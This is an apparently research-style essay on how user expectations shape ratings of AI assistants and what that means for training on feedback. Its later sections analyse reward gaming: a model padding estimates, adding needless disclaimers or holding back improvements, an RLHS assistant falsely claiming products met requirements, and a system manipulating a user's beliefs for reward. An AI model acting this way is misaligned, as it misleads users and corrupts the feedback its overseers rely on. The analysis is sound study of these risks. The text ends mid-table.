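Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give a change to a random half of a group of users for a few weeks and compare the two halves. Random assignment gives both halves the same average baseline at the start, so in the model the first difference in their scores equals the difference in quality. Each half then adapts to its own version, and a difference of 10 shrinks to 3.3 after five periods. If users adapt this way, a longer test measures the difference in quality less accurately.

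Analysts usually worry about the opposite error. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, define a novelty effect as a fading desire to use new technology, and a primacy effect as use that grows as people adopt the technology. In one test at Microsoft, a button on the MSN home page opened the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, then fell quickly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early. The researchers think people were confused and kept clicking to try to reach Outlook.

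A fading score can therefore mean that a change was never much good, or that it was good and people got used to it. To measure the fading, Sadeghi and colleagues describe a method that other researchers had proposed earlier. One group gets the change from the start, a second gets it later, and a third never gets it. Once the first two groups both have the change, any difference between them comes from experience with it. In the model, people who have had an upgrade for five periods score it 3.3 and people who have just received it score it 10, so experience accounts for −6.7. This difference doesn't show why the scores fell, but taking the upgrade away from some of the experienced users would help explain it. Users who had adapted to a real benefit would feel a loss, while those who had only enjoyed the novelty would hardly mind.

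Short tests seem to identify the better version fairly well. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that novelty effects are common but that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Short tests are less reliable for estimating the size of an effect. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

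The exceptions often involve quality. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their queries at first, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

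These results come from services such as feeds and search engines, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. Most of the tests measured behaviour, such as clicks and return visits, rather than ratings. Two months may also be too short for a baseline to move far, given how gradually voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher.

### Why side-by-side choices hold up better

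When one person judges two answers against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out:

(q_A − r) − (q_B − r) = q_A − q_B

The result holds for any curve that rises with quality, not just a straight line, because any such curve, including the one in prospect theory, puts the two answers in the same order wherever the baseline is.

A higher baseline can widen the gap in satisfaction between two letters. With a baseline of 50, letters of quality 65 and 60 are gains of 15 and 10, so they differ by 5. With a baseline of 70, they are losses of 5 and 10. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the letters are worth −11.25 and −22.5, so they differ by 11.25. If people chose by comparing these feelings, the better letter should win more reliably as baselines rise. The stronger model's share of wins on Chatbot Arena showed no such trend in 2024, which suggests that voters compared the answers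 directly.

Even the order is safe only under certain conditions.

The first is that the same people judge both systems. The assistant with a quality of 100 scored lower than the one with a quality of 60 because each was rated by its own users, who had adapted to it. If one group had rated both against a shared baseline, the better assistant would have won by 40 points. Comparing two companies' satisfaction scores is therefore much riskier than asking one group to compare their products.

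The answers must also not change the baseline. Suppose the letter of quality 65 comes with a promise that it is polished and ready to send, which raises the reader's baseline to 75, while the letter of quality 60 comes with a warning that it is a rough draft, which lowers the baseline to 50. The better letter is now a loss of 10 and the worse one a gain of 10, so a reader who judges each letter against the baseline set by its introduction would choose the worse one.

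Finally, quality in this argument is a single number. Suppose that answer A scores 70 for accuracy and 50 for warmth, and answer B scores 60 for both. People used to B's mix see A as a gain of 10 in accuracy and a loss of 10 in warmth. Loss aversion makes that loss count as 22.5, so A is worth 10 − 22.5 = −12.5 to them and they prefer B. People used to A's mix prefer A for the same reason, since B would gain them 10 in warmth but lose them 10 in accuracy. With loss aversion, a baseline can therefore change even a side-by-side choice between answers with different strengths. The regular users of GPT-4o who disliked GPT-5 may have been in this position.

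People ordinarily see one answer at a time, and they may rank answers differently when comparing them than when rating each alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies of such reversals. Someone reading a single answer can easily judge its tone but may not notice a missing fact, though the omission is obvious next to an answer that includes the fact. In this case the comparison is more informative but predicts everyday satisfaction less well.

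### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Comparisons take effort to collect, while users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings as they use a product. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method for training on such ratings. Although it is named after the two psychologists, the method doesn't track what users expect.

Each training example consists of a prompt x, an answer y and a label, good or bad. The method compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in reply to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, then

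R(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

v = σ(β × (R − z₀)) if the label is good

v = σ(β × (z₀ − R)) if the label is bad

loss = the average of λ × (1 − v)

R is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The function σ, the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ is a weight that can differ between good and bad labels. Training lowers the loss by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

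The reference point z₀ is the average of R over the answers that the model in training would write. This average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. If an answer has become twice as likely, R is about 0.69. With z₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, v is then 0.62 if the answer is labeled good and 0.38 if it is labeled bad. A crude change that raises R for good answers also tends to raise z₀, so the model has to learn what distinguishes a good answer to make progress.

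Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written, and they represent this comparison with z₀. But they calculate z₀ entirely from the two models' probabilities, so for the same prompt and models, it is identical for the delighted applicant of 2023 and the disappointed one of 2024. Only the applicants' labels differ. Training on the first label makes the model more likely to write the letter, and training on the second makes it less likely, so drift in users' standards affects training without being corrected for.

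The method also departs from prospect theory in other ways. It replaces the original value curve with σ because the original made training numerically unstable. By default, it gives good and bad labels equal weight, which removes loss aversion. The paper acknowledges that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the training method matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that needs pairs of answers. Removing z₀ lowered one model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 4 points, which shows that z₀ is useful in training but isn't evidence about how people judge text. Most of the labels came from splitting preference pairs and marking the preferred answer good and the other bad, so those experiments did not test what happens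 when people's standard for "good" changes.

The method gives little weight to examples whose R is very far from z₀, so labels that strongly conflict with what the model has learned have less effect on training. This might limit the damage from outdated labels, but it may also reduce the effect of correct labels that are hard to learn, because the method can't distinguish the two.

The paper also proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves preferences between those answers unchanged, which matches the argument about side-by-side choices, but changes each answer's perceived value if the reference point stays fixed. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, with a reference point of 0 and β = 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred, and their values are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(1) = 0.73. If both rewards fall by 3, the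 chance is still 73%, but the values drop to 0.27 and 0.12. You therefore can't tell from preference data alone whether people find both answers good or both bad.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add how people misjudge probabilities, the half of prospect theory that the original method left out. They assume that people misjudge a model's possible answers as they misjudge gambles. On instruction-following, this change let a model trained on a fixed set of answers match one trained on fresh answers of its own. Their version still defines outcomes as ratios of model probabilities. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares Kahneman–Tversky Optimization with a newer method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model to separate thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones. Both methods learn from the labels as users gave them.

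*ToolRec* (2026) applies Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to an assistant that suggests queries to device users, and tests it on live traffic. The assistant learns from whether people click on its suggestions. Training penalises a suggestion strongly only if both the user's behaviour and a separate measure of usefulness count against it. This could also help if people stop clicking on good suggestions because they have got used to them.

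## Do lower expectations lead to higher ratings?

In the previous section's model, people's baselines change only as they gain experience. But a company can also change them by how it describes a product, for example by introducing the same chatbot as an expert or as a beginner. If people judge a product by how far it exceeds their expectations, introducing the chatbot as a beginner should lead to higher ratings. Experiments with AI have found this effect, the opposite effect, and no effect.

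### Contrast and assimilation in one formula

A modest description should raise a rating through contrast, because the product is a pleasant surprise, and lower it through assimilation, because people see the flaws they expected. Both can act on the same rating. With q for quality and e for expectation,

rating = q + (k − a)(q − e)

where k is the strength of contrast and a is the strength of assimilation. (In earlier formulas, a was the speed of adaptation.)

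Suppose the cover letter has a quality of 60 and the applicant expects 50. If k is 0.5 and a is 0.2, contrast adds 5 points and assimilation subtracts 2, so the rating is 63. An applicant who expected 70 would rate it 57. If k is 0.2 and a is 0.5 instead, the first applicant rates it 57 and the second 63. Lowering expectations by one point changes the rating by k − a, so it raises ratings only if k is greater than a.

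With loss aversion, an accurate description can earn the best rating. Suppose a is 0.4, while k is 0.6 for shortfalls and 0.3 for surprises. The letter then gets 59 from someone who expected 50, 60 from someone who expected 60, and 58 from someone who expected 70.

### The toddler and the trained professional

The clearest evidence for contrast comes from *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), a study in which hired customer-support workers posed as an AI travel assistant. Participants chose flights and a hotel with the assistant's help in a text chat. Before the chat, they read that the bot was modelled on a trained professional, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler, or they read no description. Earlier raters had judged the professional and the executive competent and the other two not, and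 had judged the professional and the toddler warmer than the executive and the teenager. The workers didn't know what each participant had read.

| Average on a 1–5 scale | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying the bot (separate group, who never used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

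People who expected less gave higher ratings. Their expectations of usability were 0.69 points lower and their ratings were 0.44 points higher, so k − a in the formula is about 0.64. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent AI makes mistakes. However, even the high-competence group rated the bot above what they had expected, so the groups differed mainly in how far the bot exceeded their expectations.

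Describing a bot slightly modestly may not be enough to raise its ratings. A second experiment with 120 people, which brought the total to 260, used five descriptions of increasing competence: a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate and a trained professional. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, significantly higher than the 3.35 to 3.55 for the three most competent characters. No other pair of descriptions differed significantly.

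Describing the bot as warm had the opposite effect. People who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23, compared with 3.85) and talked to it for about four minutes longer. But they were no more willing to keep using it, and they did not rate it significantly warmer afterwards. So the evidence for assimilation here is limited to how people treated the bot.

These results depend on the bot being good. The skilled human playing the bot easily exceeded what people expected of a chatbot in 2020, and each chat lasted only 15–20 minutes. An AI that performed no better than its modest description would not surprise users. Most people have since used chatbots and might not believe that one resembles a toddler.

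### The AI placebo effect

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that helps patients because they expect it to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues looked for a similar effect by telling people that an AI would help them with word puzzles, though there was no AI.

In the clearer of two experiments, 75 people solved 40 puzzles without help and another 40 with an imaginary AI system that supposedly read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. They expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved 61% in both cases, but afterwards still thought they had done better with the AI. The higher expectation led to a higher rating of the same performance, which is called assimilation.

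In the other experiment, with 255 people in separate groups, the webcam story did not significantly change expectations or later ratings. A simpler story, that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, raised both. In each experiment, people with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles, but they may just have known they were good at puzzles. Performance stayed the same when the researchers changed the description.

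von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried something similar with a computer mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with an ordinary mouse, which the researchers twice presented as having AI support. The students expected to do better with the AI, but did not afterwards rate the mouse as more usable or the task as easier. Their speed and accuracy did not change either. In the formula, this result means that k and a were about equal, perhaps because both were close to zero. The sample was large enough to detect only a medium-sized effect.

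### Language models with false labels

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of modern chatbots. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six GPT or Claude models and showed them a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the assigned model for a third of participants, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest, so someone using GPT-5 might believe it was GPT-3.5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

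Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who had read the unflattering one. The difference narrowed with use but did not disappear. So assimilation was stronger than contrast, and underselling a model led to lower ratings.

Oversold models finished with higher ratings than undersold models, even though ratings of oversold models fell with use and ratings of undersold models rose. A company that measured only the change in ratings might wrongly conclude that underselling had worked.

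The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were closer to the model's wording. People with an undersold model contributed more themselves. The quality of the results, as scored by GPT-5, depended only on which model people were really using. Underselling therefore seems to have made users do some extra work without improving what they produced.

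Changes in people's impressions were linked to whether the model had met their expectations (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales) but not to the quality of the results (−0.01 and 0.11). *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) also found that people were more satisfied with a chat-based search session if the first and last answers met their expectations. These correlations don't show what caused the satisfaction, since a good answer can meet expectations but please people for other reasons.

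The experiment by Morabito and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectation management at least as much as the models themselves. Participants rated a single model whose name they thought they knew, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena don't know which models they are judging.

### Why the experiments disagree

A modest description raised ratings in the travel experiment and lowered them in the language-model experiment. One possible reason is that people overlook small surprises but react strongly to large ones. The gap between a toddler and a skilled travel agent is much larger than the gap between two generations of a model.

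How easily people could check the results may also matter. A traveller can see whether a hotel has wifi and fits the budget, but whether an acronym is funny is a matter of opinion. In the puzzle experiments, people could tell whether they had solved a puzzle but not whether the AI had helped. An experiment by Michalco and colleagues, described by Kosch and colleagues, also suggests that this matters. Favourable reviews of a video game raised players' ratings if the game lived up to them, but lowered ratings if players did not enjoy it.

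Participants in these experiments also answered different questions. A person might be pleased with a supposedly basic bot and willing to use it again, yet rate it as less intelligent than a supposedly advanced one. None of the experiments varied the size of the surprise, the ease of checking and the question asked separately, so they can't show which mattered most.

### When people can judge for themselves

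*When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* (Habel, Alavi and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea that assimilation weakens when customers look closely. The researchers asked 327 filmgoers what they expected before a film and how satisfied they were afterwards. A one standard deviation increase in expectations directly lowered satisfaction by 0.079 standard deviations. It also improved people's opinion of the film by 0.268 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of improvement in opinion raised satisfaction by 0.786. The indirect effect was therefore 0.268 × 0.786 = 0.21, and the total effect was about +0.13.

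The total was +0.53 for viewers who said they had followed the film least closely and −0.17 for those who said they had followed it most closely. However, people tend to follow a film more closely when they are enjoying it. Filmgoers also choose films they think will suit them, and if they choose well, high expectations will go with high satisfaction even without assimilation.

In a second study, the researchers therefore set expectations at random. They gave 129 people reviews that praised or criticised a restaurant's staff, then showed them a video of a waitress serving two guests. Some participants had to count how often the guests made eye contact, which left them less able to judge the service. The others watched closely and had a 15-second break to think about what they had seen. Good reviews raised the distracted viewers' ratings of the service by 0.58 points but did not raise the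 attentive viewers' ratings.

Habel and colleagues conclude that companies should raise expectations when customers are unable or unmotivated to judge a service. The restaurant experiment supports this advice less than it seems to. Among distracted viewers, good reviews raised satisfaction by 0.25 points by improving opinions of the service, but also lowered it directly by 0.44 points. The total effect was about −0.19, compared with about −0.66 for attentive viewers. By these estimates, lower expectations led to higher satisfaction in both groups, though the difference was smaller among distracted viewers and the direct effect was only borderline significant.

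The third study followed the spending of 3,704 airline customers for a year after a flight. On average, their expectations before the flight made no difference to their spending. Higher expectations went with increased spending only among customers who put very little effort into judging the flight.

If this pattern holds for AI, a modest description should raise ratings more for a coding assistant, whose programs either run or fail, than for a chatbot that answers questions about unfamiliar history. Praise should also inflate ratings most where users are least able to notice mistakes.

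### Exaggerated waits and broken promises

Restaurants and call centres have long lowered customers' expectations as a tactic. For *Influencing audience satisfaction by manipulating expectations*, Shepperd, Sweeny and Cherry (2007) rang a phone company's customer-service line 20 times and found that the recorded estimate of the wait was 14.5% too long on average. At four chain restaurants, estimates averaged 42 minutes for waits that averaged 37. Of 20 staff at another restaurant, 18 admitted to overstating waits on purpose, and eight said a manager had told them to.

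Shepperd and colleagues asked 42 restaurant hosts to imagine how a couple would feel if they got a table ten minutes earlier or later than expected. The hosts predicted ratings of 7.5 out of 9 for the early table and 4.0 for the late one. Two of them thought the couple might be angry about the early table because they would feel manipulated. The study shows that staff believe in the tactic, but it doesn't show that the tactic works, because the researchers didn't ask customers.

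Lowering expectations suits waiting times well because customers can measure a wait exactly and have little control over it. The researchers warn that low expectations could do harm where effort matters, for example if a patient who expects a slow recovery stops trying. A person who thinks a chatbot is poor might similarly give up after one bad answer when a clearer request would have worked. Experience also limits the tactic. In 2000, Republicans lowered expectations for George W. Bush before his first presidential debate, but the researchers say this worked less well in 2004, after voters had watched him speak for four years.

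Exceeding a promise may be no better received than keeping it. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Extra Credit for Delivering on Promises* describes experiments by Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley, in which people reacted badly to broken promises but were about as grateful for a kept promise as for an exceeded one. In one experiment, students imagined buying concert tickets for row 10. Worse seats made them unhappy, and better seats left them slightly less happy than row 10 did.

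In the formula, this means that k is greater than a when the result falls below the promise, and about equal to a when it exceeds the promise. A company therefore gains by not promising too much, but gains nothing by promising less than it can deliver. People seem to treat keeping a promise as a matter of honesty, and doing more than promised doesn't make someone more honest. The toddler experiment may have produced a different result because a description of a chatbot's character is not a promise.

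Even asking people what they expect can lower their ratings. *The Great Expectations Effect*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports field studies by Chezy Ofir and Itamar Simonson. Shoppers who stated their expectations before entering a supermarket rated it lower on the way out than shoppers who weren't asked. Both groups visited the same store, so stating an expectation probably made people compare the visit with it more closely. In the formula, that would raise k, which lowers ratings if the store falls short of expectations.

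Another of their studies changed what people compared the supermarket with. Before shopping, some people rated a company with a poor reputation, while others rated a well-regarded company or the supermarket itself. Those who had rated the company with a poor reputation later gave the supermarket the highest marks. A chatbot company could try the same thing by reminding users how bad the previous version was, without making modest claims about the new one.

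This effect also matters for the AI experiments, because in most of them researchers first asked participants about their expectations. They asked every group, so the question can't explain the differences between groups. But it may have strengthened contrast in all of them. If so, assimilation would be stronger in ordinary use, where nobody asks about expectations. Khadpe and colleagues avoided part of the problem by never asking participants whether the bot had met their expectations.

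### Happiness and the tone of a conversation

In one study, expectations appear to have an effect within a conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a GPT-4 chatbot with 193 who wrote short journal entries about the same topics. Afterwards, everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot users were happier on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was largest for painful ones such as depression and guilt. The chatbot users spent about five minutes on each topic and the journal writers about one minute, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

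The researchers explain people's happiness by the gap between the emotional tone they expected and the actual tone. They measured happiness directly but did not ask participants what tone they expected. Instead, they assumed that everyone expected a neutral tone for the first message, a 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tone of their own first message after that. The "actual" tone was GPT-4's score for the participant's messages, not the chatbot's replies, so the gap measures how people's own writing changed.

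Let F be the tone of a person's first message, M the average tone of the middle ones and L the tone of the last. The fitted model is then

happiness = 2.20(F − 5) + 0.55(M − F) + 0.97(L − F) + a constant

If the weights are in the original units, this can be rearranged as

happiness = 0.68F + 0.55M + 0.97L + a constant

The second version leaves out expectations and predicts only that people whose messages are more cheerful will be happier, but it fits the data exactly as well as the first. The weight on F in the second version is positive. It would be negative if people judged the conversation against its starting point, because a gloomier start would then make the same ending feel better.

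The study shows that people felt better after talking to the chatbot than after writing a journal, and that happier people wrote more cheerful messages. It doesn't show that people felt happy because the chatbot exceeded their expectations. To test that, researchers could randomly tell people to expect either a cheerful or a sober chatbot, give everyone the same chatbot, and compare their happiness afterwards.

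### The cost in lost users

Even when a modest description improves ratings, it can make people less interested in trying the product. In the third experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, 80 people read a description of the bot and said how much they wanted to try it. Describing the bot as highly competent raised their interest from 1.50 to 2.95, and describing it as warm raised it from 1.96 to 2.48. The bot described as a toddler scored only 1.63, although it had earned the best ratings from people who used it. Average ratings miss this loss of interest because people who never try a product don't rate it.

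Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, modelled this trade-off for a company launching a new product. Customers form an expectation partly from advertising and partly from other information about the product's real quality:

expected quality = w × advertised quality + (1 − w) × actual quality

Higher expected quality makes people more likely to buy the first time but less satisfied with what they get, which makes them less likely to buy again. The best quality claim balances these effects. Kopalle and Lehmann estimated several parts of the model from a survey of 200 shoppers about car tyres. The table shows their results for tyres that last 37,500 miles on average.

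| Advertised life of the tyres | Chance of a purchase in the first period | Chance of a purchase in the second period | Profit if later sales count three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 miles | 25.3% | 41.5% | 7.60 |
| 40,000 miles | 27.3% | 42.3% | 7.85 |
| 60,000 miles | 29.4% | 41.1% | 7.76 |

Understating the tyres' life lowers sales in both periods because, although buyers are more satisfied, too few people try the tyres. Profit is highest with a claim of 45,000 miles, an exaggeration of about 20%. The differences in profit are small, though, and the model leaves out legal penalties and damage to a company's other products. It also leaves out assimilation at the moment of use, which would make exaggeration more attractive.

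The best claim is lower when customers care more about the gap between expected and actual quality, when they believe the advertising, and when future sales matter more. It is higher when customers are slow to revise their expectations or are satisfied regardless of quality. In a survey, Kopalle and Lehmann asked 111 business students to choose how many miles to advertise for tyres that lasted 40,000 miles on average. The students chose an average of 48,860 miles for an unknown brand that wanted sales in its first year, and 37,278 for a well-known brand with long-term goals and demanding customers who learned quickly.

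In this model, some features of chatbots favour describing them modestly. A subscriber may use one every day for years, so later use matters far more than the first visit, and users soon find out how good it is at tasks they can check. But new users can usually switch to a rival in seconds, so a discouraging first description could drive them away. Lowering expectations is therefore most likely to help when people are already committed to using the system, can see for themselves that it is good, and will find it much better than described. An example is an employer introducing a coding tool that all its programmers have to use. Lowering expectations is most likely to backfire when the answers are hard to judge or when people are still choosing between products.

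To avoid losing users, Khadpe and colleagues suggest advertising a competent assistant and lowering expectations once the conversation has begun. The bot might say, for example, that it is still learning and may get things wrong. They did not test this. The assistant itself would then be managing users' expectations, and a model trained on ratings might learn to do that without being told.

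## Could a system trained on satisfaction learn to manage expectations instead of helping?

Khadpe and colleagues advised designers to lower users' expectations on purpose. Training a system on user ratings could teach it to do the same without anyone intending it. No published study appears to have shown this, but there is evidence for parts of the argument. The strength of the incentive to lower expectations depends on when users give their ratings and how many of those ratings the training adds up.

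### The argument

Users' ratings depend partly on their baseline, and a system's words and pacing affect that baseline. Training on these ratings makes whatever raises them more common. If all of this holds, a system can learn to lower users' expectations even when that doesn't help them.

A system could learn to manage expectations without planning to. Suppose a model in training writes thousands of replies, and a few happen to open with "This is a difficult one." If users rate those replies slightly higher, training on those ratings makes the opening more common, whether or not the task was difficult.

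Ratings can't prevent this, as the cover letter example shows. An applicant who expects a letter of quality 60 and gets one feels neither a gain nor a loss. On the prospect theory curve, a letter of quality 70 would be worth 7.6. So would the original letter if a remark beforehand had lowered the applicant's expectation to 50. The rating is the same in both cases, but the remark is much easier to produce than the better letter.

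The argument is weaker if people also respond to quality itself. In the earlier formula that gives quality a weight of 0.3, raising quality by ten points adds 10 to satisfaction, while lowering expectations by ten points adds only 7. Training would then favor lowering expectations mainly when a model can't easily improve its answer. Lower expectations also raise ratings only where contrast is stronger than assimilation, and experiments with AI have found results in both directions.

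### Honest warnings and padded ones

Expectation management could take several forms, and each resembles something a good assistant should do.

| Behaviour | Honest counterpart | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a routine task hard | Warning that the system often fails at such tasks | Whether it fails more often at the tasks it calls hard |
| Saying that a ten-minute job will take an hour | Allowing for things that may go wrong | Whether jobs overrun about as often as they finish early |
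| Adding disclaimers to every answer | Expressing doubt about the claims most likely to be wrong | Whether the claims with disclaimers are wrong more often |
| Writing a weak first draft and then rescuing it | Writing a quick draft to check the direction | Whether the first draft improves when the user allows only one |
| Holding back an improvement | Delaying it until it works reliably | Whether the system could already have delivered it safely |

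An honest estimate may also leave people pleasantly surprised. An estimate is honest if it matches the system's record. A system that estimates a 70% chance of finishing each of a hundred tasks should finish about 70 of them.

A cautious estimate can be honest too, if the system describes it correctly. Someone with a train to catch may want to know when a job will almost certainly be done, because they care more about it overrunning than finishing early. If the job usually takes ten minutes, "almost certainly within an hour" can be accurate, but "about an hour" is not.

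Developers can check the first three behaviours in the table by comparing what a system says with what then happens. The last two may involve no false statement, so to detect them developers would have to find out what the system could have done, for example by giving it the same task with and without the chance of a second reply.

### Holding back an improvement

The baseline model shows how much a system could gain by holding back. Suppose the value of a gain is x^0.88, as in prospect theory, and the baseline closes 20% of the gap each period. An improvement of 10 is worth 7.6 in the first period. The gap then shrinks to 8, 6.4 and so on, and each period's value is 0.8^0.88, or about 0.82, times the one before. The total is

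10^0.88 / (1 − 0.8^0.88) = 7.59 / 0.178 ≈ 42.5

Two improvements of 5, so far apart that users have fully adapted to the first before the second arrives, earn

2 × 5^0.88 / (1 − 0.8^0.88) = 8.24 / 0.178 ≈ 46.2

The second schedule earns about 9% more, although users wait longer for half of the benefit. The difference comes entirely from diminishing sensitivity, which makes two small gains worth more than one large one. If value were proportional to the gap, both schedules would earn 50.

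| Schedule | Total value | Quality lost by waiting (points × periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at once | 42.5 | 0 |
| 5 now, 5 after 5 periods | 44.1 | 25 |
| 5 now, 5 after 10 periods | 45.2 | 50 |
| 5 now, 5 after users have fully adapted | 46.2 | 5 for every period of waiting |

The incentive to hold back is weak. In the first period, the full improvement gets a rating of 7.6 and half of it gets 4.1. A system that waits five periods to deliver the other half gets a higher total only if training adds up the ratings from at least 17 periods. If people also put even a small weight on quality itself, above about 0.06, waiting five or ten periods is worse than delivering the full improvement immediately. A rival could also offer the full improvement in the meantime.

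Lowering expectations with words doesn't have this drawback, because the user gets the same answer just as soon. So if training does teach a system to manage expectations, the system seems more likely to add needless disclaimers and pad its estimates than to hold back improvements.

### Ratings before and after the result

A system can get higher ratings by raising or lowering expectations, depending on when the user gives the rating. A user who has just received advice doesn't yet know how it will turn out, so the rating reflects their expectations, and an optimistic answer gets a higher rating than a cautious one. Once the user knows the result, the same optimism can lower the rating, because the result falls further short of what the user expected.

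*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first case with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. The researchers trained small Llama models on a larger model's judgments of which of two conversations was better. In one condition, the larger model saw only the conversation and the customer's decision. In the other, which the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it also saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement.

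When the judge didn't see outcomes, satisfaction rose throughout training, while the customers' real benefit fell until it was negative. A model trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them qualified.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. The researchers scored the benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

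| Average result | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have slightly preferred the assistant that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

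Liang and colleagues explain that hindsight removes the reward for false optimism because what the assistant says about a product can change only what the customer buys, not how the product turns out. But in their mathematical argument, they assume that customers value an outcome the same way whatever they expected. If ratings depend on the gap between outcome and expectation, an assistant could still gain by describing a good television as mediocre.

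The experiment showed no sign that the assistant learned to manage expectations. If it had undersold products, ratings should have risen once people knew the outcome, but the average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. Underselling would also have been risky in this setting, since a customer who thinks a suitable television is mediocre may not buy it. But the test was not very sensitive, because people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. A language model also provided the judgments for training, so the assistant never had to please a person with their own baseline.

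The same product can have both incentives. A programmer who runs the code before rating it already knows whether it works, so modest promises may raise the rating. Someone who asks whether to change careers usually rates the answer long before learning how the decision turns out, so encouragement is likely to raise the rating more than modest promises would.

### One reply or a long relationship

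If the reward model scores each reply separately, training gives a model little incentive to shape a user's baseline. Lowering expectations for later conversations earns no reward, because the update doesn't depend on anything the user does later. But a disclaimer at the top of a reply can lower the reader's expectations of the rest, so this kind of training could still favour disclaimers.

Training over a whole conversation can let the model gain more from managing expectations, though how much depends on how the training combines the ratings. Suppose a user expects 60, and the assistant writes a draft of quality 50 followed by replies of quality 60. The draft scores −10 and lowers the baseline to 58, so the next reply scores 2, the one after that 1.6, and so on. These gains add up to 10, which cancels the loss. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the weak draft lowers the total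 score by 12.5. But if the user rates only the second reply, and that rating stands for the whole conversation, the weak draft raises the score from 0 to 2.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a general framework for this problem. In standard reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects the user's evaluations, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so it may earn more reward by changing how the user judges.

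In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first, and the system loses 100 points, but once he believes the theories he gives it 100 points each time it shows him more. Over three or more steps, the system scores the most points by converting him, even though he originally wanted never to be shown such material.

A baseline fits the framework if θ is simply the baseline, r:

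reward(t) = v(q(t) − r(t))

r(t+1) = r(t) + a × (q(t) − r(t)) − d(t)

Here v is the value curve, q is quality and a is the speed of adaptation. The new term, d, is how far the system's words lower the user's expectations. The system controls both q and d, and increasing either can raise its reward.

The system's gain from d depends on which baseline training uses to judge each reply. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which apply most directly here.

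| Objective | Baseline used to judge each reply | Does lowering the baseline pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's baseline at that moment | Yes, while it stays low |
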